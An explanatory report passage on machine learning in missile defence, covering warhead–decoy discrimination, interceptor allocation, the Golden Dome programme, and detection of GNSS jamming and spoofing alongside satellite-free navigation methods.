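Software can't tell a warhead from a balloon decoy by its path, because in a vacuum the two follow the same path if they are released together, despite their difference in weight. *An Overview of Sensors for Long Range Missile Defense* adds that both are too small for present sensors to distinguish by shape. The software has to use less direct evidence, much of it about how the object rotates.

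A warhead usually spins for stability, and its axis traces a small cone around the direction of flight, as a leaning top does. This motion is called precession. Debris has nothing to steady it and tumbles. A radar can pick up the difference in several ways. The strength of the echo rises and falls as the object turns. A radar with a wide band of frequencies can also split the echo by distance, with a resolution of

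Δr = c / 2B

where c is the speed of light and B the bandwidth. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase*, simulated a radar with a bandwidth of about 1 gigahertz, which gives slices 15 centimetres deep. A warhead a metre long and lying along the line of sight would cover about seven slices, enough to estimate its length and count its brightest points.

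Motion also shifts the frequency of the echo by 2v/λ, where v is the speed toward the radar and λ is the wavelength. At the 9.5 gigahertz that Wei and colleagues used, an object closing at 7 kilometres a second shifts the echo by about 440,000 hertz. A part of its surface that wobbles at one metre a second changes that shift by only 63 hertz. This small variation is the micro-Doppler signature, and its pattern over time shows whether the object is precessing or tumbling.

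Infrared sensors measure the heat an object radiates towards them, which depends on its temperature and on how much of its surface faces the sensor, so its brightness to the sensor changes as it turns. A balloon has a thin skin that stores little heat, so it warms in sunlight and cools in shadow faster than a solid warhead.

Wei and colleagues show how a classifier can use such features. For each radar, the software computes summary numbers from the echoes, such as the average strength, the spread and the apparent length, and discards those that add nothing. A program trained on labelled examples then gives each class a probability. If one radar's classifier gives 0.7 for warhead, 0.2 for decoy and 0.1 for debris, the method adds a "don't know" share of 0.3, which is one minus the highest score, and divides everything by the new total of 1.3. The result is 0.54 for warhead, 0.15 for decoy,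 0.08 for debris and 0.23 for "don't know". A central program combines the results from five radars, giving more weight to radars that appear reliable on the training examples and whose results agree with the others. Agreement is useful evidence when the errors come from random noise, but much weaker evidence if one well-made decoy misleads all five radars in the same way.

Other groups turn the micro-Doppler ripple into a picture and train an image-recognition network on it, rather than using hand-designed summary numbers. *Space Target Classification Improvement by Generating Micro-Doppler Signatures Considering Incident Angle* explains that such a network finds its own features during training.

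In *Physics-Informed Simulation and Time-Series Classification of Ground-Based Infrared Radiant-Intensity Sequences*, Wang, Song and colleagues (August 2026) simulated the infrared brightness of precessing or tumbling cones, cylinders and prisms, as a telescope on a 3,200-metre mountain would record it. They produced 5,120 brightness curves, each 80 seconds long, in eight classes of shape and motion. Their network identified the right class 86.2% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. If errors were independent, it would label all ten objects in a cloud correctly about 23% of the time, although confusing two kinds of debris would do no harm.

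All the data came from one simulator, and the researchers did not label any class as warhead or decoy. Every object also began at the same temperature, 300 kelvin. A GMD kill vehicle could not record an 80-second curve, because it detects the objects, as points of light, only about a minute before impact. *On Model, Algorithms, and Experiment for Micro-Doppler-Based Recognition of Ballistic Targets* (Pallotta, 2017) describes a better test, of a radar classifier on real as well as simulated data.

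An imperfect classifier can still be useful, as a made-up example shows. The American Physical Society reports that GMD would fire four or five interceptors at each object it could not identify. If it could not tell one warhead from 20 decoys, firing four at each object would take 84 interceptors, and GMD has 44. If a classifier recognised 90% of warheads and mistook only 10% of decoys for warheads, it would flag about three objects on average, which would take 12 interceptors. However, there would be a 10% chance that no interceptor was fired at the real warhead.

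### When the enemy designs the decoys

By the same arithmetic, better decoys could erase this gain. If the share of decoys mistaken for warheads rose from 10% to 60%, the classifier would flag about 13 objects, and firing four interceptors at each would again take more than the whole stock.

Simulated launches used for training may differ from real ones. In discrimination, an opponent deliberately widens that difference, and can do so after the defence has finalised its software. The opponent can make decoys resemble the warhead, make every object look different from every other, or change the warhead's appearance, such as by enclosing it in a balloon that looks like the decoys. An American laboratory had begun its first study of such devices by 1960, according to *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, a history from the Washington think tank CSIS.

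Researchers have to guess what the enemy will do in order to label their training data, and their guesses differ. Wei and colleagues assume that decoys precess as warheads do, but with a wider wobble. *Classification of Space Objects by Using Deep Learning with Micro-Doppler Signature Images* assumes that decoys tumble like debris. A network trained on tumbling decoys could score very well in its own tests and still mistake a steadily spinning decoy for a warhead, because only warheads spun steadily in its training data. It might also dismiss a tumbling warhead as a decoy. The American Physical Society notes that a warhead probably will tumble unless its makers deliberately spin it, and that the public doesn't know whether any American intercept test has included a tumbling warhead.

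A classifier can only exploit differences that exist in the sensor readings. If an enemy could make warheads and decoys give the same range of readings on every sensor, no amount of computing or training data would let a program do better than guess from the expected number of each. But matching a warhead in infrared, at several radar frequencies and in its motion, all at once and for many minutes, is much harder than matching it on one sensor. For that reason, a 2012 review by the U.S. National Academies recommended long observation by both radar and infrared sensors, with the results merged. The Pentagon chose smaller improvements to the existing system instead, according to the American Physical Society.

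### The physicists and their critics

The American Physical Society concludes that no missile defence system built so far has proved effective against realistic intercontinental missile threats, and that the capabilities of American systems will probably stay low for 15 years. Its study considers only North Korean attacks of one missile or ten in quick succession, and leaves out the larger Russian and Chinese forces.

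The evidence comes largely from the test record. GMD interceptors destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. If these were 20 trials of one design, the true success rate could be anywhere between about 32% and 77%, but the tests involved several designs of kill vehicle. Only two tests used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile. The organisers timed every successful test so that the sun lit the target brightly against a dark sky. *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (2019), from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the programme, found no realistic decoys in any test up to 2018. Where decoys did fly, they were much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead, and engineers had programmed the interceptor in advance to use that difference. The tests also provide little data for training a classifier, because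 there have been only 20 in a quarter of a century and their decoys were easier to tell from a warhead than realistic ones would be.

The Missile Defense Agency, which builds the system, rejected the same conclusion when the American Physical Society first published it. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reports that the agency pointed to recent successful tests, praise from senior officers and a favourable report by the Pentagon's testing office. According to the society, that office has since found that GMD, with its full set of sensors, has demonstrated an ability to stop a small number of missiles carrying simple countermeasures. The physicists accept that it may have some capability against such an attack. The two sides therefore disagree less about the tests than about whether a country that can build an intercontinental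 missile could also build good decoys. American intelligence agencies judge that North Korea has probably developed countermeasures, but it has not shown them in a long-range test.

Other supporters argue that missile defence is useful even if it can't stop every warhead. *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that it deters attacks and gives leaders time and options in a crisis. This may well be right, and the American Physical Society deliberately leaves such benefits aside. But a defence can make an attacker doubt that an attack would succeed without being reliable enough for leaders to count on. A president who overestimates the classifier could take risks that the defence doesn't justify.

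A second way to deal with decoys is to hit the missile while its engines are still burning, before it can release them. The burn lasts only a few minutes, so an interceptor in orbit has to be close enough to reach the missile in that time, and most of a constellation is over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. The American Physical Society calculates that defending against one North Korean Hwasong-18 would take at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit, and that defending against ten fired together would take about 16,000.

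### Which interceptor for which object?

Once the software has scored the objects, the next step is to assign interceptors to them. For example, a defence might have three interceptors for four objects and have to launch all three at once. A classifier gives each object a probability of being a warhead, and each interceptor destroys its target with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The table shows how much each successive interceptor adds to the expected number of warheads destroyed.

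| Object | Probability of being a warhead | First interceptor adds | Second adds | Third adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.540 | 0.216 | 0.086 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.360 | 0.144 | 0.058 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.029 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

The first interceptor at A adds 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The second helps only if the first misses, so it adds 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.216. Picking the three largest numbers in the table puts two interceptors on A and one on B, and the defence can expect to destroy 1.116 warheads.

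Now suppose the classifier has D wrong because its wobble resembled a decoy's, and a correct reading of the evidence would have given it 0.90, like A. The best allocation would then have been one interceptor each for A, B and D, which would destroy 1.44 warheads on average. Relying on the label, the defence still fires twice at A and once at B, and does not fire at D. The chance that no warhead gets through falls from about 22% to under 5%.

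The opposite mistake does less harm. If D's true probability of being a warhead is 0.05 but the classifier gives it 0.90, the defence wastes an interceptor on it, and the expected number of warheads destroyed drops from 1.116 to 0.93. That loss of 0.186 compares with 0.324 for a missed warhead in this example. Designers therefore have reason to make the classifier err toward "warhead", but the more it does so, the faster the defence uses up interceptors.

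Firing several interceptors at one object helps less if they can all fail for the same reason. At the 55% success rate of the tests, four independent shots would have about a 96% chance of at least one hit. But if there were a 30% chance that shared software made all four kill vehicles pick the same wrong object, the overall chance would drop to 67%, and no number of extra interceptors could raise it above 70%. Copying one classifier into every kill vehicle would create this risk, whether the classifier was learned or programmed.

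In the example the interceptors are interchangeable, so taking the largest numbers in turn gives the exact answer. Real interceptors differ in position and speed, so the chance of a hit depends on which interceptor is sent at which object. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) describes the general problem as NP-complete, meaning no known method is sure to find the best answer quickly when there are many interceptors and objects. With 44 distinct interceptors and ten objects there are 10⁴⁴ possible allocations. In practice, programs look for a good allocation instead of the best one. The same paper proposes giving the task to a large language model.

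Reinforcement learning is another way to allocate interceptors. A program plays out many simulated battles and adjusts itself to favour the choices that scored well. Gaudet, Drozd and Furfaro (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike*, trained a program that came close to the result of a conventional optimisation method and ran about 1,000 times faster. They studied attacking weapons choosing targets on the ground, so the result applies to interceptors only by analogy. Faster allocation also doesn't correct labelling errors. In the four-object example, anyone can find the best allocation by hand, but the defence still leaves D alone because the label was wrong before the allocation began.

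### Golden Dome

The United States now plans to tackle this problem on a national scale. *Dome of Delusion* (Moric, 2025) recounts that President Trump, impressed by Israel's Iron Dome, ordered an "Iron Dome for America" on 27 January 2025. The system, since renamed Golden Dome, is meant to combine sensors and interceptors on land, at sea and in space against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. The Pentagon has not published the design.

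Golden Dome's director, General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, has made command and control the first priority. In January 2026 he described the software as a "glue layer" connecting the services' existing command systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*. Six companies had been working on it since July 2025, and SOFX reports that Lockheed Martin, RTX and Northrop Grumman joined them in March 2026. The nine companies have no lead contractor. They divide the work among themselves and can vote out a member that falls behind.

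Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who heads the Army's space and missile defence command, summed up the aim as "any sensor, best shooter" in Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026). Today a battery usually fights with its own radar, launchers and control post. Under the new scheme, a radar in one state could guide an interceptor from another. This greatly increases the number of possible pairings between radars and launchers, and means a wrong label can reach every launcher in the network.

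Test results are scarce. SOFX reports that Guetlein said in March that the new software had performed comparably to the Missile Defense Agency's existing system in a live demonstration, but doesn't give the measure used. Two larger tests followed, one of them in June at White Sands in New Mexico. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) quotes the programme's deputy director, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, as saying they were meant to validate software and new links from sensors to weapons. Guetlein called the tests very promising but gave no figures. How crews will use the system is still unsettled. Military Times reports that a task force of about 100 people has been working out the concept of operations with some 300 participants since February, and that its deputy commander conceded in October that there was "a lot we still have to figure out".

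Estimates of Golden Dome's cost vary with what they cover. Trump said in May 2025 that the shield would cost $175 billion and be working before his term ends, according to Science News' *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ plan has a major obstacle*. Guetlein raised the figure to $185 billion in March 2026 for an architecture that extends to about 2035, although DefenseScoop reported $180 billion in August. The Congressional Budget Office, which prices programmes for Congress, estimated more than $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein replied that this estimate did not describe what he was building, according to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*. Outsiders can't tell which estimate is more accurate while the design is secret. Congress has appropriated about $25 billion so far. The Pentagon asked for $17.5 billion for fiscal 2027 through a spending package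 that Congress had not passed by October, and only about $400 million through the ordinary budget.

The first stage, due in 2028, will be modest compared with the original order. Guetlein said in September that it would protect against a "rogue nation" or an attack meant to kill the leadership, and that the full version would follow by 2035. Defense Daily suggests that the first stage could be little more than the existing GMD with extra batteries around Washington and other key sites. If so, it will have the same problem with decoys. Space-based interceptors might avoid that problem, but they are still prototypes. The Space Force has made 20 agreements worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies and hopes to demonstrate a first capability in 2028, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*.

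Fire control means calculating when and where to launch an interceptor so that it meets its target. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers see a key role for AI in the command system, but the details they give are mostly about speed. La Nación reports that Major General Mark Piper of NORAD wants an automated network able to respond in milliseconds, and that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, says the open design is meant to let in AI and commercial space technology. Guetlein said in September that the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move toward more automation as a threat accelerates. Fixed rules could handle everything Piper and Guetlein describe, as they do in the Phalanx gun on ships. Guetlein comes closest to naming a task for machine learning in SOFX's report, where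 he says that AI and directed energy (lasers, for example) are the most promising ways to cut the cost of each kill. Better discrimination would cut that cost by reducing wasted shots. By the grades of evidence used for the warning chain, Golden Dome's command software is in development, and its use of machine learning is only claimed.

Some of the programme's supporters find this too vague. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, argue that no human chain of command could approve each shot in a large attack, so somebody must write the rules for automatic fire in advance. They ask who would decide that a threat has accelerated, and which engagements the machine should refuse. They searched the contracts awarded so far and found interceptors, satellites and launches, but no rule connecting sensor to weapon and no test of one. They write from an industry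 point of view and want the government to pay for this work, but their questions apply whoever gets the contract. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons will answer those questions only in part.

### The record in combat

Missile defence software has been tested far more often in combat than in GMD's 20 trials, though against easier targets. The best-known example is Israel's Iron Dome. The American Physical Society gives its claimed success rate as 80% to 90% of the rockets it engages, but 40% to 45% of all rockets fired at the area it defends. The second figure is lower because Iron Dome engages only about half of those rockets. Its software predicts where each rocket will land and lets those heading for open ground fall. This is the simplest form of interceptor assignment. Calculating each target's value from the physics of its path needs no machine learning, and a mistake usually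 does far less harm than missing a nuclear warhead would.

Israel faced a harder test in April 2024, when Iran fired about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles. Iran had given notice of the attack, and roughly half the ballistic missiles failed on their own. The American Physical Society estimates that Israeli and American defences stopped 60% to 80% of the rest. This was a success against conventional warheads aimed at air bases, but at the same rate, 20% to 40% of nuclear warheads would have got through.

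The American Patriot system has a more uneven record in the Gulf. A congressional committee found little evidence that it hit more than a few of Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991, and in 2003 it shot down allied aircraft. In November 2017 a battery in Saudi Arabia fired five interceptors at one missile from Yemen, and the warhead still hit Riyadh's airport. Since 2023 Ukraine has used newer versions against Russian ballistic missiles.

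Nobody can tell from interception rates whether any of these systems contains a trained model. A rate depends on the software, which armies update between campaigns, but also on the reliability of the attacking missiles, the quality of the interceptor and the skill of the crew. It would take a technical description from the maker or user to establish that a battery relies on a trained model, and a comparison with the older software on the same attacks to show that the model helps.

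Automation is easier to document. Gopalaswamy and Dant describe how Israel's Home Front Command, which is responsible for civil defence, can sound an alarm within seconds of a radar detection, without human involvement. People wrote the rules beforehand and tested them against thousands of real launches. Those launches could also give a learned program for short-range defence far more real examples to train on than GMD will ever have, and developers could soon test the program on new launches.

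How far this experience applies to Golden Dome is disputed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* argues that success against simple rockets and Iranian missiles is no evidence that the larger shield will work. Physics supports much of this argument. Iron Dome and Patriot intercept inside the atmosphere, where air resistance strips away light decoys, and an intercontinental warhead travels more than twice as fast as the medium-range missiles they have faced. Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that Golden Dome's command software could eventually serve American forces overseas. If it faced real salvos there, its makers would learn how well it tracks objects and assigns interceptors, but very little about how it handles decoys in space.

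## What does machine learning do in satellite navigation, and why does warning depend on it?

Ships, aircraft and mobile radars rely on global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) for much of the time and position data they need to share tracks. These systems are the American GPS, Europe's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou. Their signals are so weak at ground level that a modest transmitter can drown them out, and interference now disturbs hundreds of airline flights a day. Researchers use machine learning to recognise interference in the signal, to locate its source using reports from passing aircraft, and to help vehicles navigate without satellites.

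### From signal delay to position and time

Each navigation satellite carries atomic clocks and continually broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver subtracts the time the signal was sent from the time it arrived, then multiplies the difference by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. A timing error of one microsecond therefore makes the distance wrong by about 300 metres.

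The clock in an ordinary receiver is cheap and may be wrong by much more than that, so the receiver treats its own clock error as one more unknown. For each satellite i it has the equation

ρᵢ = |r − sᵢ| + c·b

where ρᵢ is the measured distance, sᵢ the satellite's position, r the receiver's position, c the speed of light and b the clock error. The position has three coordinates, so there are four unknowns and the receiver needs four satellites. By solving the equations, it gets the time as well as its position, which is why power grids and telephone networks use GNSS even though they never move.

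The effect of a timing fault depends on how many satellites share it. If all four signals seem to arrive a microsecond late, the same extra 300 metres appears in every equation and is absorbed by the clock term b, so the position stays right and only the time is wrong. If one signal alone is late, the four equations still have a solution, but the position may be off by hundreds of metres and the receiver can't detect the fault. With a fifth satellite it usually can, because one bad measurement usually leaves no solution that fits all five equations. Aviation receivers have long used this check. It catches a single faulty satellite much better than it catches a set of false signals that agree with one another.

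### Jamming and spoofing

The satellites are more than 20,000 kilometres away, and Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, compares the strength of their signals to that of a couple of light bulbs. The signal arrives weaker than the background radio noise, but a receiver can still find it because each satellite repeats a known code. The receiver slides a stored copy of the code along the incoming signal until the two line up, and the shift gives the delay. Received power falls with the square of distance, so a transmitter 20 kilometres away needs only about a millionth of the satellite's power for its signal to arrive equally strong.

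Jamming drowns out the satellite signal, while spoofing imitates it so that the receiver reports a false position or time. A jammed receiver usually shows that it has lost its position, but a spoofed one may keep displaying a wrong position with no sign of a fault. According to *GPU-accelerated Direct Geolocation of GNSS Interference* (2025), civilian receivers disrupted near war zones are probably unintended victims of military electronic warfare.

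Many instruments on an airliner use its position, so a false one can affect them all. Hunt describes cockpit maps that shift by miles, corrupted clocks and ground-proximity systems that sound a pull-up warning when the aircraft is at a safe altitude. Some pilots switch off the terrain alarm and disconnect the clocks from GPS. Ron Hay, head of the international federation of airline pilots' associations, said he feared that crews would stop trusting critical warnings.

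Counts of flights affected by satellite navigation interference differ widely. Barodzka (2026), in *ADS-B Data Analysis for GNSS Interference Mapping*, gives more than 1,500 a day for 2025 but a total of only about 122,000 for the first four months of that year. At 1,500 a day, the total would be about 180,000. The smaller total probably covers only the Baltic, because TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace* reports nearly the same number for that region, citing its governments. Interference affected 27.4% of flights there in April 2025. For 2026, Hunt cites an estimate of about 900 flights a day from Benoit Figuet, whose company runs the tracking site GPSwise. Trackers use different definitions and nobody has put the two daily figures on a common basis, so the apparent fall from 1,500 may not be real.

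National counts are easier to compare over time. Latvia's air navigation service recorded 26 cases of GPS interference in 2022, 342 in 2023, 820 in 2024 and 1,276 in 2025, according to bb.lv's *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026). It recorded 379 in the first four months of 2026, 5% fewer than a year earlier. Mondo's *Mape postaju čista fikcija*, relaying CNN, gives 421 cases for Finland in January and February 2026 and 1,704 for all of 2025, so the monthly rate there rose by almost half. At sea, the Middle East crisis of early 2026 brought the highest concentration of jamming on record, according to Gaur's *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*.

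### Recognising interference in the signal

A receiver already measures each satellite's carrier-to-noise ratio, which is how strong the signal is relative to the noise. Interference enters through the antenna and affects every satellite's signal at once, so all the ratios should fall together. *Towards Simple Machine Learning Baselines for GNSS RFI Detection* (Ivanov, Wilson and Scaramuzza, 2025) describes a laboratory test in which every ratio dropped by five decibels, to about a third of its earlier value. But when a helicopter banks, some ratios fall and others rise, because the antenna tilts away from some satellites and toward others.

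Ivanov and colleagues trained a detector on this pattern, using recordings from about thirty helicopters of the Swiss Air Force and the air-rescue service Rega. Some of the flights took place during exercises with a real jammer. For each measured signal, the program computes ten simple statistics, such as the mean, minimum and spread, and a standard classifier uses them to label the whole flight as normal or disturbed. The detector classified 91% of recordings correctly and did better than more complex deep-learning models. It can also detect interference too weak to make the receiver lose its position.

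One of the ten numbers is the length of the recording. If flights in the jamming exercises tended to be shorter or longer than ordinary ones, the program could have used that difference to tell them apart, which has nothing to do with radio signals. Because each label covers a whole flight, the 91% also doesn't measure how soon a crew would get a warning.

Once a receiver has detected interference, it helps to know the type, since no countermeasure works against all of them. Soner, Aksoy and Halaçlı (2026), in *Real-time Pre-Correlation GNSS Interference Classification with Lightweight Learned Algorithms*, write the incoming signal as

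r = s + i + η

where s is the satellites' contribution, i the interference and η the noise. Their program works on r before the receiver has extracted any satellite signal. It measures how the energy is spread over frequency and also runs a small filter that follows the strongest frequency from moment to moment. If the interference is a steady tone, the tracked frequency stays flat. A tone that sweeps across the band gives a slope, and broadband noise makes the estimate wander at random. A set of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it, then picks one of seven classes, including "quiet".

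Soner and colleagues trained the program on simulated signals and tested it on signals it had not seen:

| Test data | Correct class |
|---|---|
| Simulated signals | 79.5% |
| 259 recordings from the manufacturer's own receiver hardware | 79.9% |
| About 3,500 recordings from another laboratory's receiver | 59.1% |

The second result suggests that a good simulation of a particular receiver can replace recordings from it, although 259 recordings leave an uncertainty of about five percentage points either way. The third shows a loss of 20 points on unfamiliar equipment, but part of that loss is because those recordings lasted only 10 microseconds instead of 137 and contained weaker jamming. The program is also much better at detecting interference than at identifying its type, which accounted for most of its mistakes. On simulated data, it recognised a quiet signal 99.7% of the time but broadband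 noise only 63% of the time.

The other laboratory was Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits, whose researchers have run the most thorough tests of whether such programs still work in new conditions. For *Evaluation of (Un-)Supervised Machine Learning Methods for GNSS Interference Classification*, Heublein, Raichur and colleagues (2025) set up a receiver beside a German motorway to detect illegal jammers in passing vehicles, and made further recordings indoors and in the Austrian Alps. Their networks treat each short recording as an image with time along one axis and frequency along the other.

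The reported 99.9% accuracy on the motorway data means little by itself, because one motorway test set held 39,315 clean recordings and only 55 with interference. A program that labelled every recording clean would have been right 99.86% of the time. A score that penalises missed interference more heavily than false alarms is a better guide, and the best network scored 0.95 out of 1 on it.

Accuracy fell sharply when the test data came from a different place or antenna than the training data. Heublein and colleagues report that training indoors and testing on the motorway "proved ineffective". Even two antennas side by side recorded the same interference as visibly different patterns. A network trained on all the data sets together reached about 91% accuracy, which suggests that varied training data solves much of the problem. Such data is hard to collect because jamming satellite navigation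 is illegal, so researchers need special permission or shielded halls.

A classifier with seven classes has to put the signal from a new kind of jammer into one of them, so Heublein and colleagues also tried 29 methods that model the usual data and flag whatever looks unusual. In the Alps, where signals bounce off the terrain, these methods were right only 50% to 70% of the time.

Ivanov and colleagues want simple models, whereas Heublein and colleagues recommend large networks and use one with about 11 million adjustable parameters. Both may be right for their own data, because carrier-to-noise ratios already summarise the signal, while a network given a time-frequency picture has to find the useful patterns itself. For a receiver in a missile or drone, small models have the advantage of fitting the hardware.

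Spoofing is harder to detect this way because a good imitation has the same form as the real signal. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) proposes a deep-learning detector but demonstrates it only on simulated data, and says that real-world use needs more study.

### Finding interference from aircraft reports

Civil aircraft broadcast their GPS position over a system called ADS-B, and volunteers around the world run receivers that collect the reports. Each report includes an integrity number that shows how far the aircraft's true position might lie from the reported one. Jamming lowers this number, so public interference maps rely largely on it. Ivanov and colleagues describe an earlier neural network that used it to recognise jammed aircraft over Cyprus. They note that this approach can detect interference only after it has seriously degraded the position.

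Spoofing may not lower the integrity number. Park, Lee and Son (2026), in *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks*, looked for spoofing in 607 million reports from 8,015 aircraft over Northeast Asia between December 2025 and February 2026. Their software first picks out reports that imply a speed above 650 metres a second, well over twice that of an airliner. Bad clocks in the volunteers' receivers cause many of these, so the software fits a smooth curve through the aircraft's neighbouring positions and keeps a report only if it lies far from both the curve and the previous position. It then groups the remaining reports and requires at least two aircraft to show the fault in the same area at about the same time.

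From 29 December to 31 January, an official notice warned pilots that GPS was unreliable in the region controlled from Incheon in South Korea. The method found 250 groups of anomalies in that period, none in the four weeks before and 19 in the four weeks after. An older method found 47, 56 and 30 in the same three periods, so its counts hardly reflected the notice. More than 99% of the confirmed anomalies during the notice still carried high integrity numbers, so a map based on those numbers would have missed them. The notice shows when officials were warning about interference, which may not be when it occurred, and the researchers would like independent measurements to confirm the timing. People wrote most of the method's rules and used data to set only some of the thresholds, so its success owes little to machine learning.

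Ships can serve the same purpose. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) applies a similar idea to position reports from more than 367,000 vessels. It first flags impossible movements by single ships, then groups those movements into zones.

Barodzka warns that people misread the maps made from aircraft data. An aircraft at cruising height has a clear line of sight to distant transmitters, so a red area doesn't mean that a receiver on the ground there has lost its signal. A blank area may only mean that no aircraft flew through it, and airlines avoid the war zones where interference is probably worst. Satellites can fill some of these gaps. *Wide-Area GNSS Interference Monitoring with CYGNSS GNSS-R Delay-Doppler Noise Floor Observations* (2026) uses the radio noise recorded by a group of research satellites, and checks the method at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, where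 the authorities announce interference tests in advance. The researchers counted a test as active only when several aircraft reported degraded integrity at the same moment. Other satellites in low orbit can locate a jammer.

### Navigating by pictures

When a vehicle loses satellite signals, it usually falls back on inertial navigation, which tracks position by measuring acceleration and rotation and adding them up over time. Small errors grow quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.0001 metres per second squared, about a hundred-thousandth of gravity, puts the position off by 18 metres after ten minutes and 72 metres after twenty, so another source has to correct the drift from time to time.

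A camera can provide the correction. The software slides the camera image I over a stored map picture M and computes a match score for each shift d:

C(d) = Σ I(x) · M(x + d)

The software puts both pictures on the same brightness scale, then sums over the pixels x. The shift with the highest score gives the position. The American Tomahawk cruise missile used image matching of this general kind in the 1980s, long before modern neural networks.

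Fixed matching fails when snow, long shadows or bomb damage make the ground look different from the stored picture. A learned model can reduce this problem. Engineers train a network on pairs of pictures that show the same place in different seasons and light. The network learns to turn both pictures into similar lists of numbers, and pictures of other places into dissimilar lists. The software then compares these lists instead of the raw brightness.

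If each pixel covers half a metre of ground and the match is accurate to two pixels, the position error is about a metre. If the software mistakes one crossroads for another, the error may be kilometres, so a sensible design checks every match against the inertial estimate before using it. Matching can also expose spoofing, when the ground below doesn't look like the place the satellite receiver reports. There is nothing to match over open sea or thick cloud. Gaur reports that armed forces are adding AI to drones so that they can navigate and choose targets without a radio link, though choosing targets is a separate task from navigating.

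### Navigating by the Earth's magnetism

Rocks in the Earth's crust make the magnetic field slightly stronger in some places and weaker in others. A vehicle can measure the field along its path and compare the readings with a magnetic chart to find its position, even at night or above cloud. The variations are only tens or hundreds of nanoteslas, in a total field of roughly 50,000. Hager, Nebendahl and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Airborne Magnetic Anomaly Navigation with Neural-Network-Augmented Online Calibration* that interference from other sources, including the aircraft itself, is ten to a hundred times stronger than these variations.

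Survey aircraft carry the sensor on a long boom behind the tail, away from the metal and wiring, but most other aircraft have to carry it inside. Engineers subtract the aircraft's own field with the Tolles–Lawson model. This model adds up the permanent magnetism of the airframe and the magnetism that the Earth's field induces in it, which both depend on the aircraft's orientation. Engineers find the weight of each term by flying a set pattern of manoeuvres. The model treats the airframe as a rigid body, so it can't account for a moving rudder or a pump that switches on. *Random forests for detecting weak signals and extracting physical information* (2024) explains that the model works well for sensors outside a quiet aircraft but not for those in the cockpit.

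Hager and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, keep the Tolles–Lawson model and add a small neural network that estimates only what the model leaves over. The predicted reading, h(x), is the sum of the chart value at the estimated position, the Tolles–Lawson correction and the network's output. When the actual reading z arrives, a Kalman filter, a standard method of updating estimates from noisy measurements, corrects everything at once:

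x ← x + K(z − h(x))

The list x holds the aircraft's position and speed, the Tolles–Lawson weights and all the network's adjustable numbers. The factor K divides the error among them according to how uncertain each one is.

As a simplified example, suppose the reading is 20 nanoteslas higher than predicted. If uncertainty about position contributes a variance of 300 to the prediction, uncertainty about the aircraft's own field 100, and errors in the chart and sensor another 100, the filter attributes 300/500 of the difference, or 12 nanoteslas, to a wrong position. It attributes 4 to the aircraft's field and treats the other 4 as noise. Over thousands of readings, the network gets better at predicting the aircraft's field, which makes the position more accurate and gives the network cleaner data. But a bad position could also teach the network the wrong correction, which would make the position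 worse. Hager and colleagues limit this risk by keeping the network small and relying mainly on the physical model.

With this method, the aircraft needs no calibration flight. Earlier networks needed training data from each type of aircraft, because each type has its own magnetic signature. Hager and colleagues tested their method on public flight data that the U.S. Air Force and MIT released for this purpose, and report accuracy comparable to that of models trained in advance. *Belief-Driven Quantum Magnetometer Control for GPS-Denied Navigation* (2026) describes these data. A survey company flew a Cessna Grand Caravan near Ottawa with several magnetic sensors, an inertial system and GPS to show the true position. On two flights along the same path, 18 months apart, the inertial position was already wrong by between 92 and 2,203 metres at the start of the test stretches. Researchers can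 use the data to compare methods, but flights by one light aircraft over one part of Canada can't show how well a method would work on a fighter or over poorly charted ocean.

The best published flight result comes from developers testing their own product. *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS* (2025) reports a final error of 22 metres on one flight, or 0.006% of the distance flown, which implies a flight of roughly 370 kilometres. In the best case, the error was about 46 times smaller than that of a high-grade inertial system. The system combines proprietary quantum sensors with software that removes noise and matches the readings to charts. The result shows that magnetic navigation can work well in the air, but it does not show how much machine learning contributed to the accuracy or how accurate the system would be on a typical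 flight. Under the evidence grades used for the warning chain, the technique counts as "in development".

### What warning and defence take from navigation satellites

Pictures and magnetic charts can replace the position that GNSS supplies, but not the time. Equipment that loses satellite time must rely on its own clock. A good clock that gains or loses one part in a hundred billion drifts by a microsecond in about 28 hours, while a cheap one drifts that far in seconds.

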